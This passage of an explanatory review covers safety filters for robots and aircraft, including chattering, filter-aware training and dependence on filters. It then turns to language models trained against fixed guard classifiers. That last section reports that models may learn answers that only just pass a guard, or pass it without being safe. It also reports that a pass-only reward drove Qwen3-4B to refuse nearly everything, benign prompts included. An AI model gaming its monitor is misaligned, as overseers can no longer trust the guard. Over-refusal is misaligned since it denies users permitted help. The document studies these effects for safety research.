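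- **A safe set with flat sides.** Thrust then affects every side at all times. The chattering disappeared, but the new set left out much of the safe region. The drone also crossed the new boundary briefly, although it stayed inside the old one.

### Stalling at the boundary

Even an ideal filter that works continuously can keep a policy from reaching its goal. If an obstacle stands between a robot and its goal, the policy may push straight at the obstacle while the filter cancels the push, so the robot comes to rest short of the goal. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that a barrier filter of the kind described above can add such resting points only on the boundary, where the policy's motion and the filter's correction cancel exactly. Choosing a different barrier function for the same safe set, or a different γ, does not remove them.

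An unwanted resting point does little harm if it is unstable, because the slightest disturbance sends the robot around the obstacle. A stable one traps every robot that comes near. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot among five elliptical obstacles and found three stable unwanted points. Tuning the controller and the filter together, including how the filter weighs corrections in different directions, made all the unwanted points unstable, and every simulated path then reached the goal. With a single round obstacle and a linear controller, at least one unwanted point always remains.

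Filters can also produce limit cycles, in which a system repeats the same path forever. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work for this claim but don't show a limit cycle in their own simulations. For systems with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues prove that suitable tuning of the filter prevents limit cycles. Unlike chattering, these faults can occur without delay, noise or discrete steps, so a faster filter would not fix them.

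Filters that switch abruptly can stall a learned policy too. In an example from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot had to lift an open bag without spilling its contents. A filter that switched outright between the robot's policy and a safety policy prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag.

### Looking one step ahead

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the predictive safety filter, which searches for a sequence of commands that ends in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe. If the policy's command can start such a sequence, the filter passes it. Otherwise, the filter changes the command just enough to allow a safe sequence.

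Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, showed that these filters can chatter although they plan ahead. The plan has to be safe all the way to its end, but the standard filter minimises only the first correction:

J₁ = ‖π(x₀) − u₀‖²,

where x₀ is the present state and u₀ is the first command in the plan. Letting the policy run up to the boundary costs nothing under this objective, and the large correction that it will soon require doesn't count. After that correction the policy heads for the boundary again, and the filter repeats its mistake. This happened in simulation even when the filter's model was very accurate.

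Their alternative adds up the next M corrections:

J_M = w₀‖π(x₀) − u₀‖² + w₁‖π(x₁) − u₁‖² + … + w_{M−1}‖π(x_{M−1}) − u_{M−1}‖².

The states x₁, x₂ and so on are predictions, and the weights decline by 15 percent per step. The filter predicts the policy's proposals by running the policy on a model of the system. It now penalizes plans that lead to another clash, so it intervenes earlier and more gently. The filter must be able to query the policy in advance, so the method can't be used with a human operator. It also takes about 60 percent more computation at M = 10 in the reported simulations.

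Earlier work had described chattering only in words. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues proposed two measures of it, the largest single correction and the rate of change of the input over a whole run. To calculate the second, they divide each change between successive commands by the length of a time step, square the results, add them up, and take the square root. They also recorded the overall size of the corrections and how often the filter made one.

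They tested the filters on a small drone, which tried to follow a smooth back-and-forth path extending 1.5 m to either side. The filter had to keep it within 0.75 m, so its target was out of bounds for two thirds of the time. The controller was a conventional one, not a learned policy. The averages over five flights were:

| | No filter | One-step filter | One-step filter with a penalty on input changes | Ten-step filter |
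|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of the input (m/s) | 2.59 | 30.26 | 15.86 | 6.18 |
| Largest correction (m) | – | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Overall size of corrections (m) | – | 2.96 | 2.67 | 2.03 |
| Steps corrected, out of 497 | – | 76 | 299 | 194 |

Near the boundary, the drone swung 16.3 cm from peak to peak with the one-step filter and 3.6 cm with the ten-step filter, even though the ten-step filter intervened more than twice as often. Judging the filters by their number of overrides would therefore have wrongly suggested that the drone oscillated more with the ten-step filter.

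Only the simulations included learned policies. In them, two policies trained by reinforcement learning and one conventional controller moved a cart with a pole balanced on it. The multi-step filter reduced the rate of change of the input by up to 73 percent and the largest correction by up to 52 percent.

### Why not penalise every change of input?

The third filter in the table penalizes every difference between successive commands. An earlier filter for miniature racing cars used this method, and on the drone it roughly halved the rate of change of the input. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reject it for general use because it also smooths commands that are already safe. They gave the simulated cart a rapid back-and-forth path that never came near a limit. The one-step and multi-step filters did not intervene, but the filter with the penalty pulled the cart well off its path.

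A policy may need to move abruptly in the middle of the safe region, and a safety filter shouldn't prevent it. A fixed limit on how much the input may change per step needs careful tuning, and it doesn't stop vibrations smaller than the limit.

### A humanoid that reaches for a blocked target

A learned policy may respond to a correction in ways nobody designed. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten et al., 2026) compares the same humanoid policy on the same movement with and without a barrier filter. With the filter, a correction near the torso led to a sharp forward bend and a raised knee, neither of which occurred without it. While the robot was still recovering, its hand ran into a second constraint, so the filter began correcting the recovery itself.

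In a test on a real robot, the hand's intended path passed through a ball. The filter kept the hand far from its target, and the policy responded to this error by reaching again. The robot oscillated violently and knocked the ball out of place, and the operator had to stop five of the ten trials. The policy had continued training with the filter on, but it received no information about the obstacle and no penalty for being corrected, so it repeated the blocked movement much as a policy without that training might.

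### A fighter pilot pushing at an altitude limit

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests from September 2024 in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits of the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. The tests are limited as evidence about learned policies, because the pilot was following instructions, could feel the plane move, and may have adjusted to it, but they do show how persistent pushing can affect a smooth filter on a real machine.

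The system, called Guardrails, doesn't compute a smallest correction. It mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−β·max(0, h)).

The number h measures how much room the backup manoeuvre would leave, based on a simulation from the plane's present state. At h = 0, the blending function λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Further inside the safe region, λ falls towards zero at a rate set by β. For example, when βh = 1, λ is 0.37 and the pilot keeps 63 percent of the control.

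In one test, the plane had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and then through the floor. The plane stayed within its limits, and λ never reached 1. But for about 50 seconds, as the pilot pushed against the floor, the plane bounced mildly up and down. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to fluctuations in λ, which rapidly shifted control between the pilot and the backup. They don't say what started the fluctuations. One possible cause is lag that the filter's model left out, since they note that the real actuators are much more complicated than the model assumes.

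λ has no jumps, so a smooth correction did not prevent the oscillation here. The engineers could have reduced it by making λ rise more aggressively near the limit, which would have let the backup fly the plane almost alone, or by choosing a stronger backup manoeuvre. They did neither, because they considered it a high priority that the pilot keep adequate control near the limit. A different test, with a boundary on the map instead of an altitude limit, suggests what the first option would achieve. λ was close to 1 while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll the plane across the boundary, and the plane flew steadily alongside it.

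### Smoothing the measurement first

Measurement noise can make a barrier filter chatter even if its timing is perfect. Engineers naturally respond by smoothing the measurements before they reach the filter, but in a case Malik (2026) simulated in *The Space-Time Transform*, this stopped all the chattering and left the filter providing no safety.

The simulated object started 9.3 m from a boundary and moved towards it at 6 m/s. Its command set its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and the policy always asked for the greatest possible jerk towards the boundary. Malik added noise to the measured position and velocity and ran each filter 50 times. The table measures chattering by total variation, the sum of all changes in the command:

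| Filter | Runs that stayed safe | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier | 64% | 2,186 |
| Barrier with a 5 cm buffer | 100% | 2,178 |
| Measurements smoothed first | 0% | 0 |
| Smoothing inside the constraint | 100% | 20.9 |

With smoothed measurements, the object ended up 176 m beyond the boundary. It would have travelled just as far with no filter, because 6.5 seconds under the policy's command takes it from 9.3 m to about −176 m.

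The filter failed because smoothing removed the command from its safety condition. The command sets the jerk, which affects acceleration, then velocity, then position, so a safety condition on position must be differentiated three times before the command appears in it. Smoothing adds another stage, so the third derivative of the *smoothed* position depends on position, velocity and acceleration but not on jerk. This left the filter with nothing to adjust, and the system fell back on the policy's own command. The chattering disappeared because the filter was no longer correcting that command.

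Differentiating more times makes the command reappear, but Malik shows that the guarantee then covers only the smoothed position. Smoothing introduces a delay, so the real object can cross the boundary while its smoothed position is still on the safe side.

Malik presents this as a problem with smoothing measurements in general, which is a broader claim than the simulation supports. An observer, such as the one Chen and Chen used against chattering, estimates the present state, and a filter can use that estimate in the ordinary barrier condition, where the command still appears. Errors and delays in the estimate would still be dangerous, but the filter would not lose control of the system in this way.

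Malik's remedy smooths only the part of the condition that comes from the measurements, not the command. This cut the total variation by 99 percent, and every run stayed safe. The delay still weakens the guarantee, which now allows the object to cross the boundary by a bounded amount. Another type of smoothing, with a longer initial delay, stayed safe in only 92 percent of runs.

### Filtered control barrier functions

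Smoothing can also go on the command itself. If an engineer simply smooths the filter's output, a command to brake arrives late, and the delayed command may no longer be safe. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions*, avoid this by including the smoothing in the safety condition. Their optimiser chooses a target ν, and the real command u follows it at the rate

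u̇ = (ν − u)/τ,

where a larger τ means a slower response. The safety condition applies to u, the command that the machine will actually carry out, so the optimiser takes the lag into account when it chooses ν.

Further conditions guarantee a limit on how fast the control input u can change, which a penalty on input changes does not. In a simulation of a wheeled vehicle, the steering command had to stay between −5 and 5, and at one setting it could change by at most 10 units per second. The vehicle steered around a round obstacle more smoothly than with a standard barrier filter. A penalty on input changes made little difference to smoothness, and from one starting direction it led to a state where the optimiser could find no solution.

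The guarantee holds only if, at every moment, some command satisfies both the safety condition and the limits on u. An obstacle that appears suddenly might require a faster change than the limits allow. Liu and colleagues leave the settings to trial and error or a separate tuning method. They tested the filter only in simulation, with one stationary obstacle and no measurement noise.

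## Does training a controller with its filter in place stop the oscillation?

Training a policy with its filter in place can greatly reduce oscillation, but most of the reduction seems to come from penalizing unsafe proposals. Without that penalty, the policy may perform better but still need as much correction from the filter as before. It may also become unable to work without the filter.

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward. If the filter is in place during training, the algorithm can adjust the policy to account for commands that don't get through, which it can't do if engineers add the filter afterward.

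### Three changes to the training

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested three changes to the usual procedure, separately and together:

1. Filter the actions. The policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it if necessary, and the simulator carries out the corrected version. The algorithm stores the original proposal alongside the result of the correction, so the policy learns as if the filter were part of the world.
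2. Penalise corrections. Each reward falls by α‖u − u_safe‖², where u is the proposal, u_safe is the corrected action and α is the penalty weight. A correction twice as large costs four times as much.
3. Reset to safe states. Every practice flight starts where the filter can find a safe plan. A random start might put a drone close to a limit at a speed from which no command could save it.

In simulation, a small drone had to fly a figure-eight whose outer edges lay slightly beyond the permitted space. It earned up to one point per time step for staying close to the path, so the highest possible return (the total reward for a flight) was 250. Comparison policies trained without any of the three changes, and some of them paid a fixed penalty for each step on which they broke a limit. The jerkiness measure is the rate of change of the input from the earlier tests of multi-step filters, measured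 with the filter on for every policy:

| Training | Input rate of change | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 16.4 | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 4.7 | 210 | 222 | 67.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 3.2 | 199 | 207 | 74.5% |
| All three changes, weight 0.1 | 9.4 | 213 | 11 | 0.23% |
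| All three changes, weight 1 | 7.5 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, weight 10 | 3.8 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, weight 100 | 3.0 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% |

The three changes together cut the rate of change from 16.4 in the plain baseline to 7.5 at weight 1 and 3.0 at weight 100. Results varied a lot (the baseline's standard deviation was 17.0), so small differences between rows mean little.

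The policies in the second and third rows never encountered the filter in training, yet a penalty for breaking limits made them about as smooth as the filter-trained policies with the heaviest weights. The filter clearly made training safer, cutting violations from more than two thirds of all steps to about one in 450. That matters a great deal if the training is on a real machine. The fastest filter-trained policy also passed a return of 200 after little more than half as many practice steps as the fastest of the others, although each step took about five times as long to compute.

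The table also shows how dependent on the filter a policy can become. At weight 1, the policy had the highest return of all with the filter, 214, but only 31 without it. This is probably because a small penalty lets the policy leave part of the flying to the filter, for example by commanding far too much thrust and relying on the correction. At weights 10 and 100, the return was practically the same with or without the filter.

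Every policy in the experiment still broke limits without the filter, though heavier penalties made violations rarer. The return doesn't count violations, so an equal return doesn't mean that the policy was safe alone.

### The smoothest real drone had trained without the filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then trained policies in a more detailed simulator and flew each one five times on a real miniature drone, always with the filter on. The highest possible return was 375.

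| Training | Input rate of change | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 237.3 | 263.5 |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 143.8 | 311.7 |
| All three changes, weight 0.1 | 234.8 | 314.2 |
| All three changes, weight 1 | 199.9 | 316.1 |
| All three changes, weight 10 | 154.0 | 305.5 |

With a weight of 0.1, training with the filter raised the return by 19 percent but barely changed the jerkiness. That policy had learned to do its job through the filter but still pushed against it. Raising the weight to 10 cut the rate of change by a third.

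The policy trained with the violation penalty and no filter flew most smoothly, beating the weight-10 policy on both measures. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the real task was simpler than the simulated one and that this baseline was conservative. Its caution would explain the smoothness, since a policy that stays away from the boundary doesn't keep pushing toward it and causing chattering. Training with a filter can remove that push, but other training methods apparently can too.

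### A proof that filtering need not cost performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions a filter doesn't limit what a policy can learn, though many engineers assume it does. The proof covers systems with a set of failure states that they must never enter, not even with a small probability.

The proof relies on the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, written Ω*. A car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall hasn't crashed yet, but it is already outside Ω*. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is still in Ω*. A *perfect filter* φ takes the state s and the proposed action a, and returns an action φ(s, a) that satisfies two conditions:

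1. φ(s, a) is safe, whatever the policy proposes.
2. φ(s, a) = a if a was already safe.

The filter must therefore intervene whenever a proposal is unsafe and never otherwise. Oh and colleagues then define a *filtered decision process*, which is the original system as the policy experiences it through the filter. The chance P of reaching the next state s′, and the reward r, both depend on the corrected action:

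P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

The theorem has three parts. First, the system stays in Ω* throughout training, however bad the policy is. Second, any algorithm that converges on ordinary, unchanging decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one. Third, if a policy's return in the filtered process is within a small amount ε of the best possible, then running that policy through the same filter in the original system gives a return within ε of the best that any always-safe policy could achieve there.

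The third claim rests on a comparison of the available choices. An always-safe policy in the original system chooses among the safe actions. A policy in the filtered process can propose anything, but the actions that take effect are again exactly the safe ones, because the filter passes every safe proposal and turns every unsafe one into a safe action. So for any estimate V of future returns,

max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E V(s′)] = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ · E V(s′)],

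where E is the average over possible next states and γ is a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards. Since the two problems have the same equation for the best return, they have the same best return.

The assumptions are strong. Training must start inside Ω*, the system and the rewards must not change over time, the rewards must be bounded, and a perfect filter must exist and stay fixed. The second claim also depends on the learning algorithm's usual conditions, such as enough exploration.

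Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a walled square. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and the final returns matched or exceeded those of policies without a filter.

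### Constant overrides can be optimal

The theorem concerns the actions that take effect, not the ones the policy proposes. Suppose a policy proposes an unsafe action a, and the filter replaces it with φ(s, a). If the policy had proposed φ(s, a), the filter would have left it unchanged. Both proposals lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. A policy that triggers an override at every step can therefore earn exactly as much reward as one that never triggers any. This follows directly from the definitions Oh and colleagues give, though they don't draw the conclusion themselves.

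For example, when the robot in the previous section was 25 cm from the wall, its filter allowed at most 0.5 m/s. The robot moves the same way whether the policy proposes 0.5, 1 or 10 m/s, so if the reward depends only on that motion, nothing in training discourages the policy from proposing 10 m/s.

The definition of a perfect filter also doesn't limit the size of a correction. The replacement must be safe, but it doesn't have to be the nearest safe action, so a filter that switches abruptly to a fallback manoeuvre can be perfect too. Oscillation is therefore compatible with the theorem as long as it doesn't reduce the reward. If it does, for example by pushing a drone off its path, and a smoother safe policy is possible, an optimal policy will avoid it. An engineer who wants smooth motion must reward smoothness or penalise corrections. In the car experiments, Oh and colleagues measured returns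 and violations, which don't show how often the filter corrected the policy.

### Why a policy can get stuck outside the safe set

Equal rewards can also stop a policy from learning the task. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call the underlying problem *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, which studies filters that choose the nearest safe action. Such a filter moves all the unsafe proposals that lie straight out from a given point on the boundary to that point, so they all produce the same outcome.

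Many training algorithms use a *critic*, a second network that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Training then shifts the policy's actions in the direction that raises this estimate. Markgraf and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate critic's estimate is constant along each of those outward lines, so it can guide the policy along the boundary but not back towards the safe set.

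Suppose the best speed for the robot at 25 cm is 0.3 m/s and the policy proposes 0.9. If the algorithm tries 0.8 instead, the filter still reduces it to 0.5, and the reward doesn't change. The algorithm would have to try a speed below 0.5 to find any improvement. Markgraf and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated drone that had to balance. After 50 updates, the policy's proposals were still outside the safe set, and even the corrected action wasn't the best safe one.

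This shows how an ordinary gradient method can stop before its policy is close to optimal. It is consistent with the theorem, which covers algorithms that converge and policies that are already close to optimal. Random exploration may carry the policy across the flat region, and Markgraf and colleagues point out that an inaccurate critic can help, because its errors may create a gradient there.

Some engineers make the filter the last layer of the policy network instead of part of the environment, so that the training algorithm can calculate how the corrected action changes with the proposal. The problem remains, because when the policy moves a proposal straight out from the boundary, the corrected action doesn't move and the calculated change is zero. In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing did more damage when the filter was part of the policy than when it was part of the environment,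 though with suitable extra penalties the first arrangement could match or outperform the second.

Adding a penalty for the filter's corrections again gives the training algorithm a direction in which to adjust its proposals. With a weight of 1, the penalty is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 for the proposal of 0.9 but only 0.09 for a proposal of 0.8, so training now favors moving back toward the safe set. Inside the safe set, the penalty is zero and the task reward guides training.

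The penalty also changes what the training maximises. In the ideal case this is harmless, because a policy can always propose the corrected action itself, earning the same task reward without the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore expect the method to converge, in principle, to a policy that never needs correcting.

In practice, a policy that explores at random will sometimes cross the boundary if it aims close to it. When the penalty for crossing is heavy, the safest response is to aim further inside. This may be why the simulated drone's return fell from 214 at weight 1 to 202 at weight 100, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

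### Learning to avoid overrides without a penalty

Two projects from 2026 trained policies with a filter in place, using only task reward. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), four-legged robots play a game in which each tries to reach the other's touchdown line. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. The method first trains a filter against a simulated adversary, then trains the playing policy with that filter in place.

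In a simulated tournament, the filter-trained policy won 76.5 percent of its games and completed 90 percent without a safety violation. Its strongest opponent had a net win rate (wins minus losses, as a share of games) of 0.11 against it, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 for the strongest opponents of the other methods.

Wu and colleagues also gave the same filter to rival policies that had trained without it. In the symmetric game, this made the rivals safer by up to 22 percentage points and changed their win rates by no more than 7.4 points. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter cut one policy's win rate from 68.1 to 46.0 percent without making it safer. That policy had trained in games that ended at the first violation.

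Wu and colleagues explain that the rival policies repeatedly proposed unsafe actions, triggering frequent interventions, while their own policy had learned to "cooperate with the filter". The results fit this explanation, but win rates and safety rates are indirect evidence, because a policy could play well either by avoiding overrides or by having learned to make good use of them.

The second project, *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), measures how much a policy gains by adapting to its filter. In a simulated car-circling task, a policy that trained through a learned filter had an average return of 19.2 and no violations. When the policy trained without the filter's effects on the car, the average return fell to 9.0 and 1.6 percent of the runs became unsafe.

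In another of their tests, an object on a line had to stay within a distance of 1 from the centre, but its reward was highest at a distance of 2. The trained system braked just in time and then followed the edge of the safe region. Its return was −220.6, close to the −219.4 of the best possible safe controller. Because the best safe behaviour is at the limit, the task reward does not discourage the policy from proposing actions that would go past it.

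These cases suggest that, without a penalty for overrides, policies learn to avoid only the overrides that reduce their reward. A robot that the filter stops in the middle of a feint may lose the game, so it can gain by choosing a different move. But if the filter already turns a policy's proposals into the best safe outcome, the policy gains nothing by proposing the safe action itself. Sometimes a policy doesn't learn to avoid overrides that reduce its reward, as with the humanoid in the previous section that kept reaching for a blocked target.

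### Removing the filter

Removing the filter shows what the policy has learned on its own. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to find out whether they become dependent on a filter, and answered "Sometimes". The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the results below, the filter handed control to a backup controller just before the system could become unsafe, and the penalty was a small fixed amount for each step on which the filter intervened.

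Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, instead want to remove the filter after training, because a humanoid robot has noisy sensors and little computing power to spare. During training, they combine a barrier filter with a two-part penalty. One part measures how far a proposal falls short of the barrier condition, and the other grows with the distance between the proposal and its correction, up to a cap. They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles.

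| Task and training | Success with filter | Success after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Docking in 2D, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D, penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D, penalty | 89% | 92% |
| Navigation, no penalty | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Navigation, penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The pendulum agents succeeded every time, with or without the filter. In two-dimensional docking, a penalty reduced dependence on the filter but didn't remove it, and lowered success with the filter on. Hamilton and colleagues found that the random numbers used in training could determine whether agents trained in the same way became dependent. A single successful run without the filter is therefore weak evidence about a training method.

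In the navigation task, a policy trained with the filter but no penalty did worse without the filter than a policy trained with neither, which succeeded 51.4 percent of the time. The filter had prevented collisions during training, so the first policy had little opportunity to learn how to avoid them.

The penalty alone did nearly as well as the penalty and filter together, at 91.9 percent against 92.7. The filter made more difference when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, with 87.6 percent for the penalty alone and 91.7 for both. Hamilton and colleagues likewise found that controllers run without a filter performed most consistently when they were trained without one and penalised for violations. They recommend using both a filter and a penalty where training itself must be safe.

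Yang and colleagues then ran a humanoid without a filter. It walked around obstacles even when its commands pointed straight at them, and it climbed stairs 30 cm high. Removing the filter ends any oscillation between policy and filter, but the filter's guarantee is lost too. In the navigation task, about 7 percent of runs failed without the filter and 1 percent with it.

A filter that switches abruptly may be better for training than a smoother one. Hamilton and colleagues got the most independent agents from a filter that used a precomputed safe set and switched abruptly to a backup controller, rather than one that made the smallest possible correction. They believe that intervening only at the last moment leaves the agent more freedom to explore. But abrupt switching also makes chattering more likely if the agent keeps pushing against the boundary.

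### Imperfect filters

A perfect filter requires exact knowledge of Ω*, which is rarely available for a complicated robot, so engineers often train a network to estimate which actions are safe. When the car in the experiments by Oh and colleagues used such an estimate instead of the simulated stopping test, it broke its limits during training, though less often than without a filter. The robots in the touchdown game still committed a violation in one game in ten. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to motivate their method but state that it does not provide a guarantee for their learned filter.

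Errors in the filter are more dangerous when the policy trains through it, because the policy earns reward by finding whatever the filter lets through. Zhang and colleagues trained their filter with different weights on safety relative to staying close to the policy's proposal. In the task with the object on a line, halving the usual safety weight made almost no difference, and 99.99 percent of runs stayed safe. At a quarter of the usual weight, only 0.01 percent stayed safe, and the return rose from −220.6 to −208.2.

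A filter based on the wrong model failed in the same way. It assumed the object could change speed instantly, although its braking was limited. With a cautious setting, 99.95 percent of runs were safe, but with a more permissive one the policy broke the limit in every run and had a return of −187.5. Both faulty filters allowed returns above −219.4, the return of the best possible safe controller, so an engineer who compared the systems by return alone would have chosen the least safe one.

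## What does a language model learn when it is trained against a fixed classifier?

Developers can train a language model against its guard, a classifier whose weights stay fixed. The guard scores each answer the model writes, and the training algorithm turns the score into a reward. What the model learns depends on how that reward is defined. If it depends only on whether an answer passes, the model may learn to refuse nearly everything or, as Ball and Haupt argue in *Don't Walk the Line* (2026), to write answers that only just pass. Their alternative, *Boundary Guidance*, rewards the model for answers that the guard can classify confidently.

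### Why answers could gather just below the threshold

The simplest reward is 1 if the guard passes an answer and 0 if it blocks it. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer that scores 0.49 earns the same reward as one that scores 0.01. If lowering the score further has any drawback, the model should learn to give answers that score just below the threshold.

The same effect appears in strategic classification, the study of people who change themselves to satisfy a classifier, such as loan applicants who work on their credit scores. According to *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), such people have no incentive to go beyond the threshold, because doing so takes more effort and brings no further benefit. Under the formula in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026), everyone within reach of the threshold moves exactly to it, and everyone else stays where they are.

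Suppose that answers scoring below 0.5 pass a guard, and that a model gains 1 when an answer passes and loses 0.5 for each 0.1 it lowers the answer's score. The model then benefits from moving answers that score between 0.5 and 0.7 to just under 0.5. Moving an answer down from 0.9 would lose more than it gains, and answers at 0.3 already pass. The answers between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore collect just under 0.5, forming what *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) calls a point mass.

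Language models don't pay for distance in this way, however. Developers usually charge a model for departing from its original probabilities, π₀. With a reward r and a charge of strength β, the best possible policy is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

If r depends only on passing, this formula multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. Suppose the original model gives one of three answers to a prompt: a clearly safe one with a score of 0.1 (20 percent of the time), a borderline one with a score of 0.45 (20 percent), and one with a score of 0.8 (60 percent). If training eliminates the last answer, the clearly safe and borderline answers each rise to 50 percent.

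A real pile-up near the threshold requires something that favours borderline answers. A helpfulness reward could do this, since a more detailed answer to a risky question may be more useful and also closer to the threshold. If the answer at 0.45 has a helpfulness reward 2β higher than the answer at 0.1, it becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely and takes 88 percent of their combined probability. Incomplete training might also cause a pile-up, because small changes to a blocked answer first move it just below the threshold.

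Ball and Haupt argue that the pile-up occurs but don't measure it. They compare their trained models with untrained ones and with models trained for helpfulness alone, but they never train a model solely to pass the guard. The ICML 2026 lay summary of their paper, *Don't Walk the Line*, presents the effect as a fact, which goes further than these experiments support.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded a model only for passing the guard, and the model learned to refuse. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, received a reward of 1 whenever the guard judged both its reasoning and its answer safe. With reasoning mode off, its refusal rate rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent. Most of these refusals were appropriate, because the test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones. But if the rate covers the whole set, the model also refused at least 135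 benign prompts. A flat refusal presumably scores far below the guard's threshold, so these answers probably did not cluster at the boundary.

The developers then added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing, and refusals fell to 5.3 percent. WildGuard, a different guard, rated 98.1 percent of the resulting answers safe, up from 64.7 percent before training. A much larger language model rated only 86.5 percent safe, up from 47.5 percent. Training removed about 95 percent of the unsafe answers by WildGuard's ratings, but only about 74 percent by the larger model's. Training may therefore have made some answers pass guards without making them safe. A pile-up would produce this result, but so would other kinds of guard error.

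### Why the guarded system does worst at the threshold

Boundary Guidance rests on a theorem. Let t be the guard's score for an answer, U₀(t) the average value of passing an answer with that score, and U₁(t) the average value of blocking it. The theorem assumes that U₀ never rises as t rises, U₁ never falls, and the two are equal at the threshold τ. The guard then always makes the better choice, so the value of the whole system is U(t) = max{U₀(t), U₁(t)}. The theorem states that U is lowest at τ.

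The proof takes each side in turn:

- Below τ, U₀(t) ≥ U₀(τ) = U₁(τ) ≥ U₁(t). Passing is at least as good as blocking, so U(t) = U₀(t), which is never less than U(τ).
- Above τ, U₁(t) ≥ U₁(τ) = U₀(τ) ≥ U₀(t). Blocking is at least as good, so U(t) = U₁(t), which is again never less than U(τ).

For example, suppose the score is the true probability that an answer is harmful. Passing a harmless answer is worth 1, and passing a harmful one is worth −2. Blocking a harmless answer is worth −1, and blocking a harmful one is worth 0. Then U₀(t) = (1 − t) − 2t = 1 − 3t and U₁(t) = −(1 − t) = t − 1, and the two lines meet at t = 0.5.

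| Score | Value of passing | Value of blocking | Value of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | −1.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

At 0.5 the guard is wrong half the time whatever it does.

This holds even if the threshold isn't in the best place. If a cautious developer moved it to 0.3, the system's value would drop there from 0.1 to −0.7, and −0.7 would still be the lowest value at any score. The theorem does require a score that tracks harm. Ball and Haupt show that U₁ has the required shape if a higher score never means a lower probability of harm, if blocking is worth at least as much for harmful answers as for harmless ones, and if neither of those two values falls as the score rises.

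The theorem only compares scores on the same side of the threshold. In the example, scores of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same margin, but the system's value is 0.7 at the first and −0.1 at the second. Moving an answer from 0.1 to 0.95 would increase its margin but reduce the system's value. Ball and Haupt combine the margin with a measure of helpfulness because a reward based on the margin alone ignores which side of the threshold the score is on.

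### How Boundary Guidance trains a model

The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|,

where u is a helpfulness score from a separate model. On the unsafe side, the second term pushes in the opposite direction from the penalty that engineers use for drones, so it pays a language model for turning a score of 0.6 into 0.9. The justification is that the guard will block the answer anyway, and a blatantly unsafe answer is easier to catch.

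Ball and Haupt trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Gemma-2-9B against Llama Guard 2. The training set had 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. Each model went through the full set once, with answers cut off at 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words.

GPT-4.1 then rated what a user of the whole system would receive from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harmfulness. Blocked answers automatically scored 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmfulness. Ball and Haupt trained each model only once per setting, so their significance tests cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

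### What changed after training

The table gives helpfulness first and harmfulness second:

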